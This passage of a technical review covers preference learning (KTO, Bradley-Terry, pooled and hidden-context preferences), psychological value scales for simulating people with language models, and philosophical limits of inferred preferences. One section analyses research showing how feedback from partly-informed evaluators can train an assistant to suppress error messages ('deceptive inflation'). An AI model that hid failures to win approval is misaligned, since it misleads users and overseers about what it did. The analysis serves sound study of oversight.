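λ_bad × σ(k(z₀ − r)) if it is marked bad

Training maximises the average value. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a reply has little influence on training if the model already makes it very likely or very unlikely. This protects the model from some mislabelled replies, but it can also prevent it from learning from hard examples that it needs.

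The method keeps less of prospect theory than its name suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the 1992 curve because it made training unstable, and they left out the part of the theory about how people distort probabilities. By default, λ_good and λ_bad are equal, so there is no loss aversion. When one kind of reply is more common, they recommend weights that make the good replies count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones in total, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They chose that range because it did well on benchmarks, and suggest that preventing toxic output may require giving bad replies more weight. The most important difference is that Tversky and Kahneman asked people about money they could win or lose, while r measures a change in the model's probabilities, and a rater gains nothing when it goes up.

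KTO works well as a training method. With GPT-4 as the judge, a small model's replies beat reference answers 65% of the time after KTO and 60% after DPO, each within a margin of about 4 points. KTO still reached 63% when it used only one reply per prompt, which meant 72% less data. On a test of school mathematics, replacing DPO with KTO raised another model's score from 40% to 53.5%. But nobody measured how the raters weigh gains and losses, so these results are weak evidence about people. *Humanline* (2025), a follow-up, restores the part of the theory that KTO leaves out by sampling replies during training in a way that imitates people's tendency to overweight extreme outcomes.

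Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, you can't tell from comparisons alone whether people were choosing between two good replies or two useless ones. Suppose two replies score 1 and 0 and the reference point is 5, so both are disappointing. If 10 is added to each score, both are excellent, but the model still predicts a 73% preference for the first reply. Marking replies as good or bad supplies a rough zero point, though it may differ between raters.

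### What the evaluator can't see

People can only compare what they notice and understand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns that labellers work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does when evaluators see only part of what happened. In their model a person forms a belief about the events behind an observation o, and compares expected returns under that belief:

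P(o over o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

G is the total reward of what really happened. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. The following numbers are invented. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6 units to the user. A failure is worth −5 if there is an error message and −6 if the assistant hides the message, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software, which is worth 0. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −0.6.

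| Assistant's policy | True average | Average as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 |

Training on this evaluator's comparisons would teach the assistant to hide errors. Mild suspicion wouldn't prevent this, because the evaluator would prefer a log that shows errors only if they thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

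Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where the same events always produce the same observation. If training favours a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy differs from the best one in at least one of two ways. It may lead people to overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), or it may sacrifice real reward so that people underestimate it less (overjustification). Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

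A developer who knows what evaluators believe can correct for those beliefs by crediting their approval to what they thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary training had failed, and it found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The developer can therefore infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from the evaluator's choices, and infinitely many pairs of values have the same average. Where no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. That is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results about wrong discount rates, but it requires the developer to know roughly what evaluators believe.

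Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video approved of a hand that was merely in front of the ball, because it seemed to be grasping it. Lang and Forré write the apparent value of an observation as

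Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present) × (how much they like that feature)

If the developer knows that the evaluator believed the ball was grasped, her approval becomes evidence that grasping is good. The ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover the combinations of features that can actually occur. If she thinks the ball is lifted every time it is grasped, her approval can't show whether she likes the grasping or the lifting. Since nobody has a full list of the features people use, Lang and Forré suggest building the model of the evaluator's beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is theoretical, and they haven't tested the suggestion.

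*RLHS* (2025) proposes a simpler remedy, asking evaluators for feedback after they have seen simulated consequences of an AI's advice. The paper proves that the largest possible error in comparing two policies is multiplied by γ with each further step the evaluator sees. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over 1 unit, this maximum error falls from 9 units with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps. The simulation still has to be accurate, and the evaluator has to understand it.

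### When the people differ

So far, one person has done all the comparing, but developers usually pool the answers of many. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B by 3 units, and 40% prefer B by 6. Each person chooses by softmax, so those who favour A choose it 95.3% of the time and those who favour B choose A 0.2% of the time. The pooled share for A is

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 57%

and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a score about 0.3 higher than B's. But the average difference in utility is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, which favours B.

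Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the preference model. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. Mentioning the grant therefore gets a low pooled score, even though it would only slightly annoy the majority and could determine whether a poorer student can afford to go.

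When every pair is equally likely to come up, a preference model trained on many people's pooled comparisons provably ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. This can produce odd results. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks whichever reply they rank higher. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B gets the higher score, although most people prefer A. If developers had left out C, which is nobody's first choice, A would have come first.

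The ranking can also depend on how often each pair appears in the training data. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested this with language models that predict the outcomes of events rather than people's tastes. When the training pairs were unevenly sampled, the learned ranking differed from the Borda count ranking in 107 of 153 conditions.

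Pooled scores do rank options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Otherwise, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. If everyone always picks their favourite, for example, reducing the minority's preference for B from 6 units to 2 makes the average favour A by 1 unit but changes nobody's answers. Softmax errors add some information, but not enough here, since the original 57% could also come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also notes that many noisy comparisons from people who share one utility function recover it up to a constant, but that this doesn't straightforwardly work when people's utility functions differ.

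Changing the training method doesn't necessarily help. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people contradict each other, KTO's default setting makes the majority's reply relatively more likely. They count this as an advantage because DPO can produce the minority's reply more often. In the example, however, favouring the majority would mean producing A, which has the lower average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of scores for each reply, so that developers can at least see where people disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which reply was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, with nothing to label which was which. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. This fell to 13% with a model that learned a range and rated each reply by the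 bottom 1% of its range. That model was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at picking the more helpful reply to harmless prompts (66% compared with 68%).

Richer data can supply some of the missing information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying which types of people are in the pool requires rankings of at least three replies. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long people take to decide. It assumes that each person's decisions follow a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger. With the numbers above, B's supporters would take about 55% as long to decide as A's, which would suggest that they care more.

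### Whose unit is it?

The claim that B is better on average depends on adding one person's units to another's. Comparisons don't justify this because they reveal only the size of a preference relative to the noise in that person's choices, as do the walks of the two residents with identical habits. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about noise that varies between prompts.

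If B's supporters are simply more decisive, with a β of 2 instead of 1, a preference of 3 units would produce the same choices as a preference of 6 did before. The average difference becomes 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, and A is now better. The method based on response times makes a similar assumption, that everyone waits for the same amount of evidence before answering. A careful person who waits for more evidence answers more slowly, and the method would wrongly treat that delay as a sign of indifference.

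Even if everyone's answers were equally noisy, giving a unit of utility the same weight for everybody would be a moral choice. A developer who maximises average utility lets people with strong preferences outweigh a larger group with weak ones. This helps the poorer students in the grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count ignores the strength of preferences and counts only who prefers what. Both methods give people a reason to misreport either how much they care or how they rank the options. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators changed their answers when they believed they were training a system.

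### Approval and value

None of this prevents a developer from predicting approval. If 57% of people choose A over B, a score that predicts 57% gives the right probability for the next person drawn from the same pool, whatever the average utility. The evaluator in the installation example will prefer the assistant that hides its errors, so a score that predicts this is also accurate. Such a score should remain accurate as long as the people, their information, the question and the kinds of options stay much the same.

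Training a system to maximise a preference model's score changes the replies being scored. If some replies look better than they are, the system learns to produce more of them, and evaluators' approval becomes a worse guide to what they would want if they knew the facts. A preference model can therefore be accurate on a test set and still be a bad target for training.

A developer can read a preference model's score as what an outcome is worth to somebody only under certain conditions. The evaluator must have understood what each option involved, or the developer must know what she believed about it. She must have judged the outcomes rather than the quality of a decision. The score must also describe one person, or people who want similar things. Even then, it measures only differences in value, in units set by the noise in that person's answers, until something like a cash prize fixes the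 scale.

The commuter's choice between two paths she has walked a hundred times comes close to meeting these conditions, but a stranger's choice between two long legal opinions after a minute's reading does not. Developers can check a doubtful case by telling evaluators what they missed and asking again. If the evaluator changes her mind after learning about the hidden error, her first score measured how the installation looked to her. If she doesn't, the score is better evidence of what she wants, though whether everything she wants should count as one of her values is a separate question.

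## Do psychological value scales help language models simulate people?

A preference model learns from choices between particular options, so its scores may not apply to other kinds of choice. Psychologists who study values instead ask people how much various broad goals matter to them, then look for the influence of those goals across many kinds of behaviour. If this works, a short questionnaire could help predict the commuter's savings and charitable giving as well as her walks. Researchers have recently given language models descriptions of people's values, hoping the models will answer as people with those values would.

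### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's original theory has ten basic values in four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. The groups form a circle in the order of the table, with self-transcendence next to openness to change. Neighbouring values are compatible, and opposite ones conflict. *Values, motivation, and physical activity among Chinese sport sciences students* gives stimulation and hedonism as a compatible pair, and stimulation and security as an incompatible one. For example, someone who gives up a safe job to sail round the world gains excitement and pleasure but loses security.

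The standard 40-item questionnaire describes imaginary people, such as someone who thinks it important to look after those close to them. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). If the theory is right, people who score high on one value should tend to score high on its neighbours and low on its opposites.

The circle of values holds better in some countries than others. In most countries, values that focus on other people (self-transcendence and conservation) oppose values that focus on oneself (openness to change and self-enhancement). The circle's other opposition, between growth and self-protection, is pronounced only in more economically developed countries, according to the meta-analysis *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*. A simulation that reproduces the full circle could therefore model people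 well in rich countries but poorly elsewhere.

### How well the scores predict behaviour

In 2003, Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared all ten values with behaviours that express them. According to *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, tradition was strongly related to its behaviours, but security only marginally. One plausible reason is that nearly everyone locks the front door, whatever they value, while few people observe religious customs unless they care about tradition. In *Values and religiosity* (2004), Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle combined 21 samples totalling 8,551 people from 15 countries and found that religious people tend to favour conservation values.

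*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* reviews later studies, which found that behaviours form much the same circle as the values they express. But the same value can lead to different behaviour in different societies. For example, people in Turkey value equality as much as people elsewhere do, but value gender equality less.

Much of this evidence is self-reported, even in large studies such as *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors*, which has over 100,000 responses from Finland. People who like to think of themselves as generous may report both generous values and generous acts, which would make value scores look more predictive than they are.

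A weak correlation adds little to a prediction about one person. Suppose h, the harm of a fall, averages 10 units across commuters, with a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.2 with security scores. For a commuter whose security score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for h rises from 10 to 11. With a 10% chance of slipping, the predicted share of icy walks falls from 73% to 71%. The standard deviation of h among people with her score is still 4.9, so the modeller would learn far more by watching her walk for a few weeks.

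### Giving a language model a value

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, wrote ten prompts based on Schwartz's definitions. One tells the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, and explains that this means social status, prestige and control over people and resources. They gave the prompts to seven language models, which then answered the 40-item values questionnaire and five others about personality or behaviour:

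- a 60-item personality test;
- 85 questions about how often the respondent does various everyday things;
- 16 questions about helping, sharing and caring for others;
- questions about how likely the respondent is to donate to nine kinds of cause;
- a game in which the player keeps 15 shekels or gives them to a partner, in which case a charity also receives 15.

The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and combined the answers into a simulated population. To compare its values with people's, they drew each group's values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. They rotated and rescaled the simulated map to best fit the human one, then scored the match from 0 to 1.

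With equal numbers of simulated people for each value, the seven models scored between 0.74 and 0.84. Real populations have a different mix, and up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. When the researchers used the human proportions and had the models answer without a value prompt for people with no dominant value, the scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.88, and the average rose from 0.79 to 0.83. Using the human proportions but leaving those people out gave an average of 0.81, so less than half of the improvement came from the proportions alone.

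For the other five questionnaires, the researchers calculated how strongly each value correlated with each answer or trait. They did this for the simulated population and for people, then correlated the two sets of numbers.

| Questionnaire | Average match across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Charity game | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.64 |
| Donations | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

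These figures use the human mix of values. With equal numbers for each value instead, the match averaged over the five questionnaires was slightly better for all seven models.

### What a matching pattern leaves out

The study tests whether values and behaviours go together in the same pattern among simulated respondents as among people. It doesn't test whether a value prompt helps predict what anyone will do, because none of the simulated respondents corresponds to a particular person.

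Even when the pattern of correlations in a simulation perfectly matches the pattern among people, the relationships can differ in strength. Suppose that three values correlate with giving to charity at 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 among people, and at 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 in the simulation. The two patterns match perfectly, with a correlation of 1. But the first value accounts for 9% of the variation in giving among people and 81% in the simulation. A charity that used the simulation to decide whom to ask for money would greatly overestimate how well people's values predict their giving.

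Some of the match may come from the meaning of the prompts alone. The everyday-behaviour questionnaire contains behaviours that psychologists chose because they express particular values. If the prompt says that a model values "pleasure and sensuous gratification", the model needs little information about people to answer that it often indulges itself. The human data are sometimes weak as well. Those for the charity game came from 46 business students, so each human correlation is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction.

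The models may also be repeating published findings. All the human correlations came from published studies, including a 2002 study of values and personality in 246 Israeli psychology students. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis, combines 60 studies on that topic. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet presumably includes descriptions of many of them. A model wouldn't need to memorise any table of correlations, because general statements such as "people who value universalism tend to be agreeable" would let it approximate many of them.

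One result is slight evidence against simple recall. In an earlier test with yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality, prompts that named a value without describing it produced the expected pattern less consistently. If the models were just recalling Schwartz's theory, the name should have been enough. But they could still be recalling the findings about behaviour. To test for that, researchers could collect new data on behaviours that nobody has compared with Schwartz's values, and run the simulation before publishing the data.

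Another practical problem is that a modeller usually won't know a person's main value, and would more likely have a completed questionnaire. Yehudai and colleagues gave the models one, though it had been filled in by a value-prompted model rather than a person. Without the value prompt, the average match with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The result depended heavily on the model. The largest OpenAI model in the study reached 0.68, while the largest Qwen model reached only 0.17.

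### Chiron

The most ambitious attempt to combine psychological scales with prediction is Chiron. In Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, the scales serve as training targets rather than prompts. The researchers started from an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B, and trained it to do three things at once:

1. Read a person's records, such as essays or questionnaire answers, and score the person on psychological traits, values and moods, 109 in all.
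2. Predict answers that the researchers had withheld from the same records.
3. Reproduce the spread of answers that groups of people gave in published experiments.

After Chiron has read the records, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Let u be the direction in which this list differs from the average person's, and let v be a direction that the model has learned for one trait. The person's score on that trait is

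a × (u · v) + b

where u and v have length 1, u · v measures how closely they line up, and a and b set the scale. Predictions of the person's answers draw on the same internal state. Training minimises

prediction error + 8 × scoring error + group error

The hope is that learning to score traits will organise the internal state in a way that also improves the predictions.

Chiron correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of withheld answers across 29 subject areas. Three leading general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, predicted between 39.3% and 41.8% with reasoning turned off. Most of these answers are choices on questionnaires, which make up 23 of the 29 areas, so the test involves little behaviour in the ordinary sense.

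The gain doesn't show how much the trait scores contributed, because Chiron was also the only one of these models trained on this kind of prediction. The obvious check would be to change the 8 in the training formula to zero and train the model again. Ye and colleagues report no such test. Their results for different questionnaires give some indirect evidence:

| What Chiron had trained on | Chiron | Best of the three general models |
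|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers in the same area (25 areas) | 52.2% | 42.5% |
| Scoring traits from the same questionnaire, but not predicting answers to it (3 areas) | 40.7% | 38.1% |
| Neither (1 area) | 34.3% | 34.0% |

Chiron's lead shrinks from about ten percentage points to less than three when it hasn't practised predicting answers in the area, and nearly disappears when it hasn't seen the questionnaire. The middle row could mean that learning to score traits helps with prediction, or that Chiron was already familiar with those questionnaires, since it read people's answers to them while learning to score. Within the first row, the World Values Survey, which covers social, moral and religious attitudes, is perhaps the closest to values. Chiron scored 71.3% on it and GPT-6 Sol scored 69.8%, a gap about as large as the uncertainty in either figure.

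Ye and colleagues do show that scores and predictions move together. They wrote notes about an imaginary person and replaced three disorganised habits, one by one, with organised ones. Chiron's score for conscientiousness rose from −0.33 to 0.89, and its prediction of how much the person would enjoy keeping employee records rose from 2.3 to 4.4 out of 5. But both outputs depend on the same notes, so they could rise together even if the prediction didn't depend on the score. As with Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, a stronger test would shift Chiron's internal state along the direction for conscientiousness, keep the notes the same, and check whether the predictions change.

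The trait scores are modestly accurate. Chiron's scores, based on a person's writing, correlated at 0.39 with the person's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the general models. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between people. The test covered the five main personality traits plus anger, anxiety, depression and empathic concern, but no Schwartz values.

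Chiron's 109 scales include Schwartz's ten values, but it was not trained on human scores for them. It learned them from simulated questionnaires and from stories written by a language model. A second language model picked the story in each pair that showed more of the value, and the researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Chiron's score for security therefore mostly reflects how other language models portray and rate security.

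Chiron also shows that a good match between patterns can hide large errors. Ye and colleagues compared the correlations between Chiron's trait scores with published correlations for 150 pairs of traits. The two sets matched well, at 0.81 to 0.82, but individual correlations differed from the published ones by 0.30 to 0.35 on average.

General models make a related mistake when they simulate groups, giving simulated participants answers that are too similar. This makes an experiment's effect look very large relative to the differences between individuals. Across 25 effects from experiments that Chiron hadn't trained on, the three general models' estimates of effect size were off by 1.3 to 3.9 standard deviations on average. Chiron, which had learned from other experiments how much people's answers vary, was off by 0.2 on average. Populations built from ten value prompts could easily be too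 uniform in the same way, and the matching scores that Yehudai and colleagues used would not detect it.

### Values, demographics, interviews and past answers

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared three other kinds of information for simulating a particular person: demographic details, a sample of the person's past answers, and a "value profile". To make a profile, a language model reads the past answers and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model reads only the description and predicts the person's other answers.

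They measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions by

information = (average loss without it) − (average loss with it)

where the loss is negative log-likelihood, the score used to test Centaur. For example, suppose a model typically gives the right answer a probability of 50% when it knows nothing about the person and 60% when it has seen their past answers. A profile that kept 70% of the information would bring it to about 57%.

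On the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements, profiles kept over 70% of the information in the past answers. Demographics usually added very little, except in the survey of American political opinions, where demographics beat value profiles because the demographics included party affiliation. Profiles and demographics together generally did better than either alone.

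It isn't surprising that past answers came first, since a profile written from them can't contain any other information about the person. At best, the profile can make that information easier to use. But someone could read their own profile and correct a line they disagreed with, which they couldn't do with a list of 200 ratings. Profiles also let the researchers sort people into groups. For ratings of toxic language, assigning each person to one of two profiles kept 60% of the usable information, and eight profiles did about as well as giving everyone their own.

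These profiles are free text, though, and needn't correspond to Schwartz's values or any other scale. A profile that describes someone as "quick to take offence at jokes about religion" may predict their ratings well, but that description is closer to a summary of their habits than to a basic value.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model much richer information. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the model used the transcripts to answer survey questions as each person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the main result as 85%, compared with about 70% for a model that knew only the person's demographics. These percentages are relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a model that scored 85% would have matched 68% of those answers. This adjustment is sensible because a model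 can't be expected to predict someone's answers better than the person can repeat them.

An interview covers a person's history, job, family and opinions as well as their values, so the 15-point gain can't be attributed to any one of these. It also can't be compared directly with the 70% that value profiles kept, because the two studies measured different things on different tasks.

None of these studies gave a model people's scores on Schwartz's questionnaire and checked whether its predictions about those people improved. That experiment would be fairly easy to run. One version of the model would get a person's answers to the 40 value questions, another would get 40 of their answers on other topics, and a third would get only their demographics. All three would predict what the person did over the following month, preferably using recorded behaviour such as donations or purchases. Value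 scores might do best on unfamiliar topics, where past answers are less relevant, but this is a guess.

### Readers disagree about which values a text expresses

Chiron's scores and value profiles both require a model to infer someone's values from what they wrote or how they answered. People often disagree about such inferences. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans judge which values a set of social media posts expressed, using the 19 values into which Schwartz's later theory divides his original ten. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed concern for all people and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

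After training and a short test on what the values mean, each participant rated 30 posts. The researchers then correlated each participant's ranking of the 19 values in a post with other rankings of the same post.

| Compared with one reader's ranking | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| Another reader | 0.20 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on readers' average ratings | 0.29 |
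| The same model adjusted to the individual reader | 0.33 |

The correlations make agreement look worse than it is. If two readers each find a single value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly below zero even though they agree about the other 17 values. Posts in which both readers find no values are left out, although the readers agree completely. The differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute size of the correlations.

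Smaller studies have found similar disagreement. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, asked five people to label the values in 50 comments about energy policy from residents of a Dutch municipality. Their agreement on values was barely above chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the topic of the comments was 0.51.

Some of this disagreement is predictable. Epstein and colleagues adjusted their model to a reader using the reader's answers to 25 questions about posts on which people tend to differ. Dobrinoiu and colleagues showed a small language model how a reader had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the comments. With ten such examples, the model's average accuracy at predicting the reader's value labels rose from 0.22 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.

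Readers' own values also seem to affect which values they find in a post. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they would find it. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19 tests. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. If so, a model of the commuter's manager might need the manager's values to predict whether she will hear a remark as loyal or merely obedient.

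Disagreement also limits what a model can learn from a single judge. Ye and colleagues built the training data for Chiron by having one language model decide which of two stories showed more benevolence or security. Half a million comparisons made the scores precise, but a person who reads the stories differently would still disagree with them, and more comparisons by the same model wouldn't change that.

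## Which inferred preferences count as a person's values?

Suppose readers agreed about every text, and a model identified exactly what influences a woman's choices. These influences would include a craving she is ashamed of and a habit of taking whichever cake is at the front of the counter. Predicting her behaviour requires both, but she might deny that either is one of her values. Anyone building an assistant for her would have to decide whether to believe her.

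### Choosing against one's own interest

Behaviourists about preference treat utility as only a summary of a person's choices. Sen (1977) points out in *Rational Fools* that, under this definition, anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, even a "raving altruist". The definition therefore rules out self-sacrifice without any evidence about how people behave.

Amartya Sen separates two ways of caring about something other than oneself. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also helps you. With commitment, you do something even though you expect another option would leave you better off. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first is annoyed, even though he admits he would have taken the small one himself. If sympathy would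 have led him to choose the small apple, he would have been happy to get it. His annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it from a commitment to good manners.

Suppose the commuter promises her husband to keep off the ice, and her share of short walks falls from 73% to 27%. With β at 1, the promise has lowered the short path's advantage by 2 units, from 1 to −1. That change could represent the guilt she would feel if she broke her word, or a belief that she ought to keep it whatever she feels. A pill that removed guilt would distinguish the two. If guilt is all that keeps her off the ice, she could take the pill and go back to the short path, but if she believes she ought to keep her word, the pill gives her no reason to break it.

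Someone who wants to keep a single utility function can accept all of this. The function can assign separate numbers to keeping a promise and to feeling guilty, and correctly predict what she does with the pill. Utility then represents everything she weighs, including things that do her no good. This defends the mathematics, but the modeller can no longer assume that raising her utility makes her better off. An assistant meant to look after her welfare would need a separate estimate of it, and Sen thinks some of the evidence for that estimate has to come from sources other than choice.

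### Wanting not to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who both crave the drug and have some desire to stop. The unwilling addict wants the desire to stop to win. The other doesn't care which desire wins, and Frankfurt calls him a wanton. *Frankfurt's Theory* defines a wanton as lacking the second-order volitions that a person has, which are desires that a particular desire should be the one that moves you to act. A second-order volition is narrower than a desire to have a desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who would like to feel a craving for drugs, to understand his patients better, but doesn't want to act on it.

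If both addicts take the drug on 95% of evenings, a softmax choice model assigns taking it a utility 2.9 units higher than abstaining for each of them. An assistant that relied on this estimate would supply the drug to both men.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a milder example from the children's game "Less Is More". A child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and gets the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, although they understand the rule. A model fitted to their pointing would represent them as preferring fewer treats.

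A defender of a single utility function can reply that the modeller has looked at too few choices. Suppose the unwilling addict would pay for a treatment that ends his craving and the wanton wouldn't. A utility function can assign lower utility to having the craving, which explains why the unwilling addict both takes the drug and pays for the treatment. Similarly, the child would presumably choose five treats over two if pointing worked normally. This reply is often right, but it depends on the person getting a chance to act on the other desire and managing to do so. An addict whose craving is too strong for him ever to reach the clinic would make the same choices as the wanton, and only what he says would distinguish them.

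Even if the modeller discovers a second-order desire, it is unclear why that desire should count for more than the one it is about. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so they just add to the number of desires in conflict. Imagine a man whose parents taught him to despise idleness, and who wishes he didn't want to rest on Sundays. Few of his friends would advise an assistant to fill his Sundays with work. A model needs second-order desires to distinguish the two addicts, but always giving those desires priority would mean treating this man badly.

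### Options that no single scale ranks

A person free of cravings can still lack a complete ranking of her options. The philosopher Ruth Chang has written about choices like the one between careers in law and philosophy. Suppose someone has thought hard about both and judges neither better. The law firm then offers another £100 a year, and she still judges neither better. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made law better, so they weren't equal. Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared. Chang argues that they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

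Softmax can explain her indecision between the careers, but not her preference for more money in the same job. Suppose she does rank the careers but can't tell which comes first, so her choices are noisy. If the careers have equal utility and £100 is worth 0.1 units, softmax predicts that the extra money will raise her chance of choosing law from 50% to only 52.5%, which fits her indecision. But it also predicts that she would choose the law job with the extra £100 over the same job without it only 52.5% of the time, when anyone would take the money.

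A better version of the reply borrows the economists' idea of hidden shocks. If the two law jobs share a shock, because whatever makes law attractive on a given day affects both equally, she always chooses the better-paid one. The philosophy job has its own shock, so her choices between law and philosophy still vary. A single utility function with shared shocks therefore fits all her choices. Chang would dispute the interpretation, since she doesn't think the woman is ignorant of an existing ranking.

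A modeller who agrees with Chang can store a range of weights instead of one. Suppose law scores 8 for income and 2 for interest, and philosophy scores 3 and 7. If w is the weight on income and 1 − w the weight on interest, law is better whenever

8w + 2(1 − w) > 3w + 7(1 − w)

which means whenever w is above 0.5. If all her attitudes tell us is that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, neither career is better. Raising law's income score to 8.2 moves the threshold to 0.49, so there is still no ranking. But the better-paid law job beats the other law job for every weight in the range, as it should. The same method would suit Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of someone torn between a poor democracy and a secure life without political freedom.

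If someone has a hidden ranking of the options, an assistant could help by estimating it. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can settle the matter by committing themselves to one, which gives them reasons they didn't have before. On Chang's view, someone who becomes a philosopher hasn't revealed that w was below 0.5 all along, and an assistant that calculated the answer for that person would have made a decision that was theirs to make.

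### Correcting choices that depend on the framing

The commuter, the addict and the would-be lawyer all have reasons for what they choose. Economists have worried more about choices that change with things nobody thinks important. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various amounts of money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Others were given the mug first and asked at what prices they would sell it back, and they typically wanted $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. The gap is hard to justify, but we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

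The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to advise a planner without deciding between the two figures. They separate the objects of a choice, such as the mug and the money, from its "ancillary conditions", which may affect the choice but which the planner treats as irrelevant to what is good for the person. The planner follows only the preferences that hold under all ancillary conditions. For someone who behaves like the typical student in both groups, the planner ranks the mug above $3 and $8 above the mug. She would take $5 over the mug when choosing but keep the mug when selling, so the planner does not rank the mug against $5.

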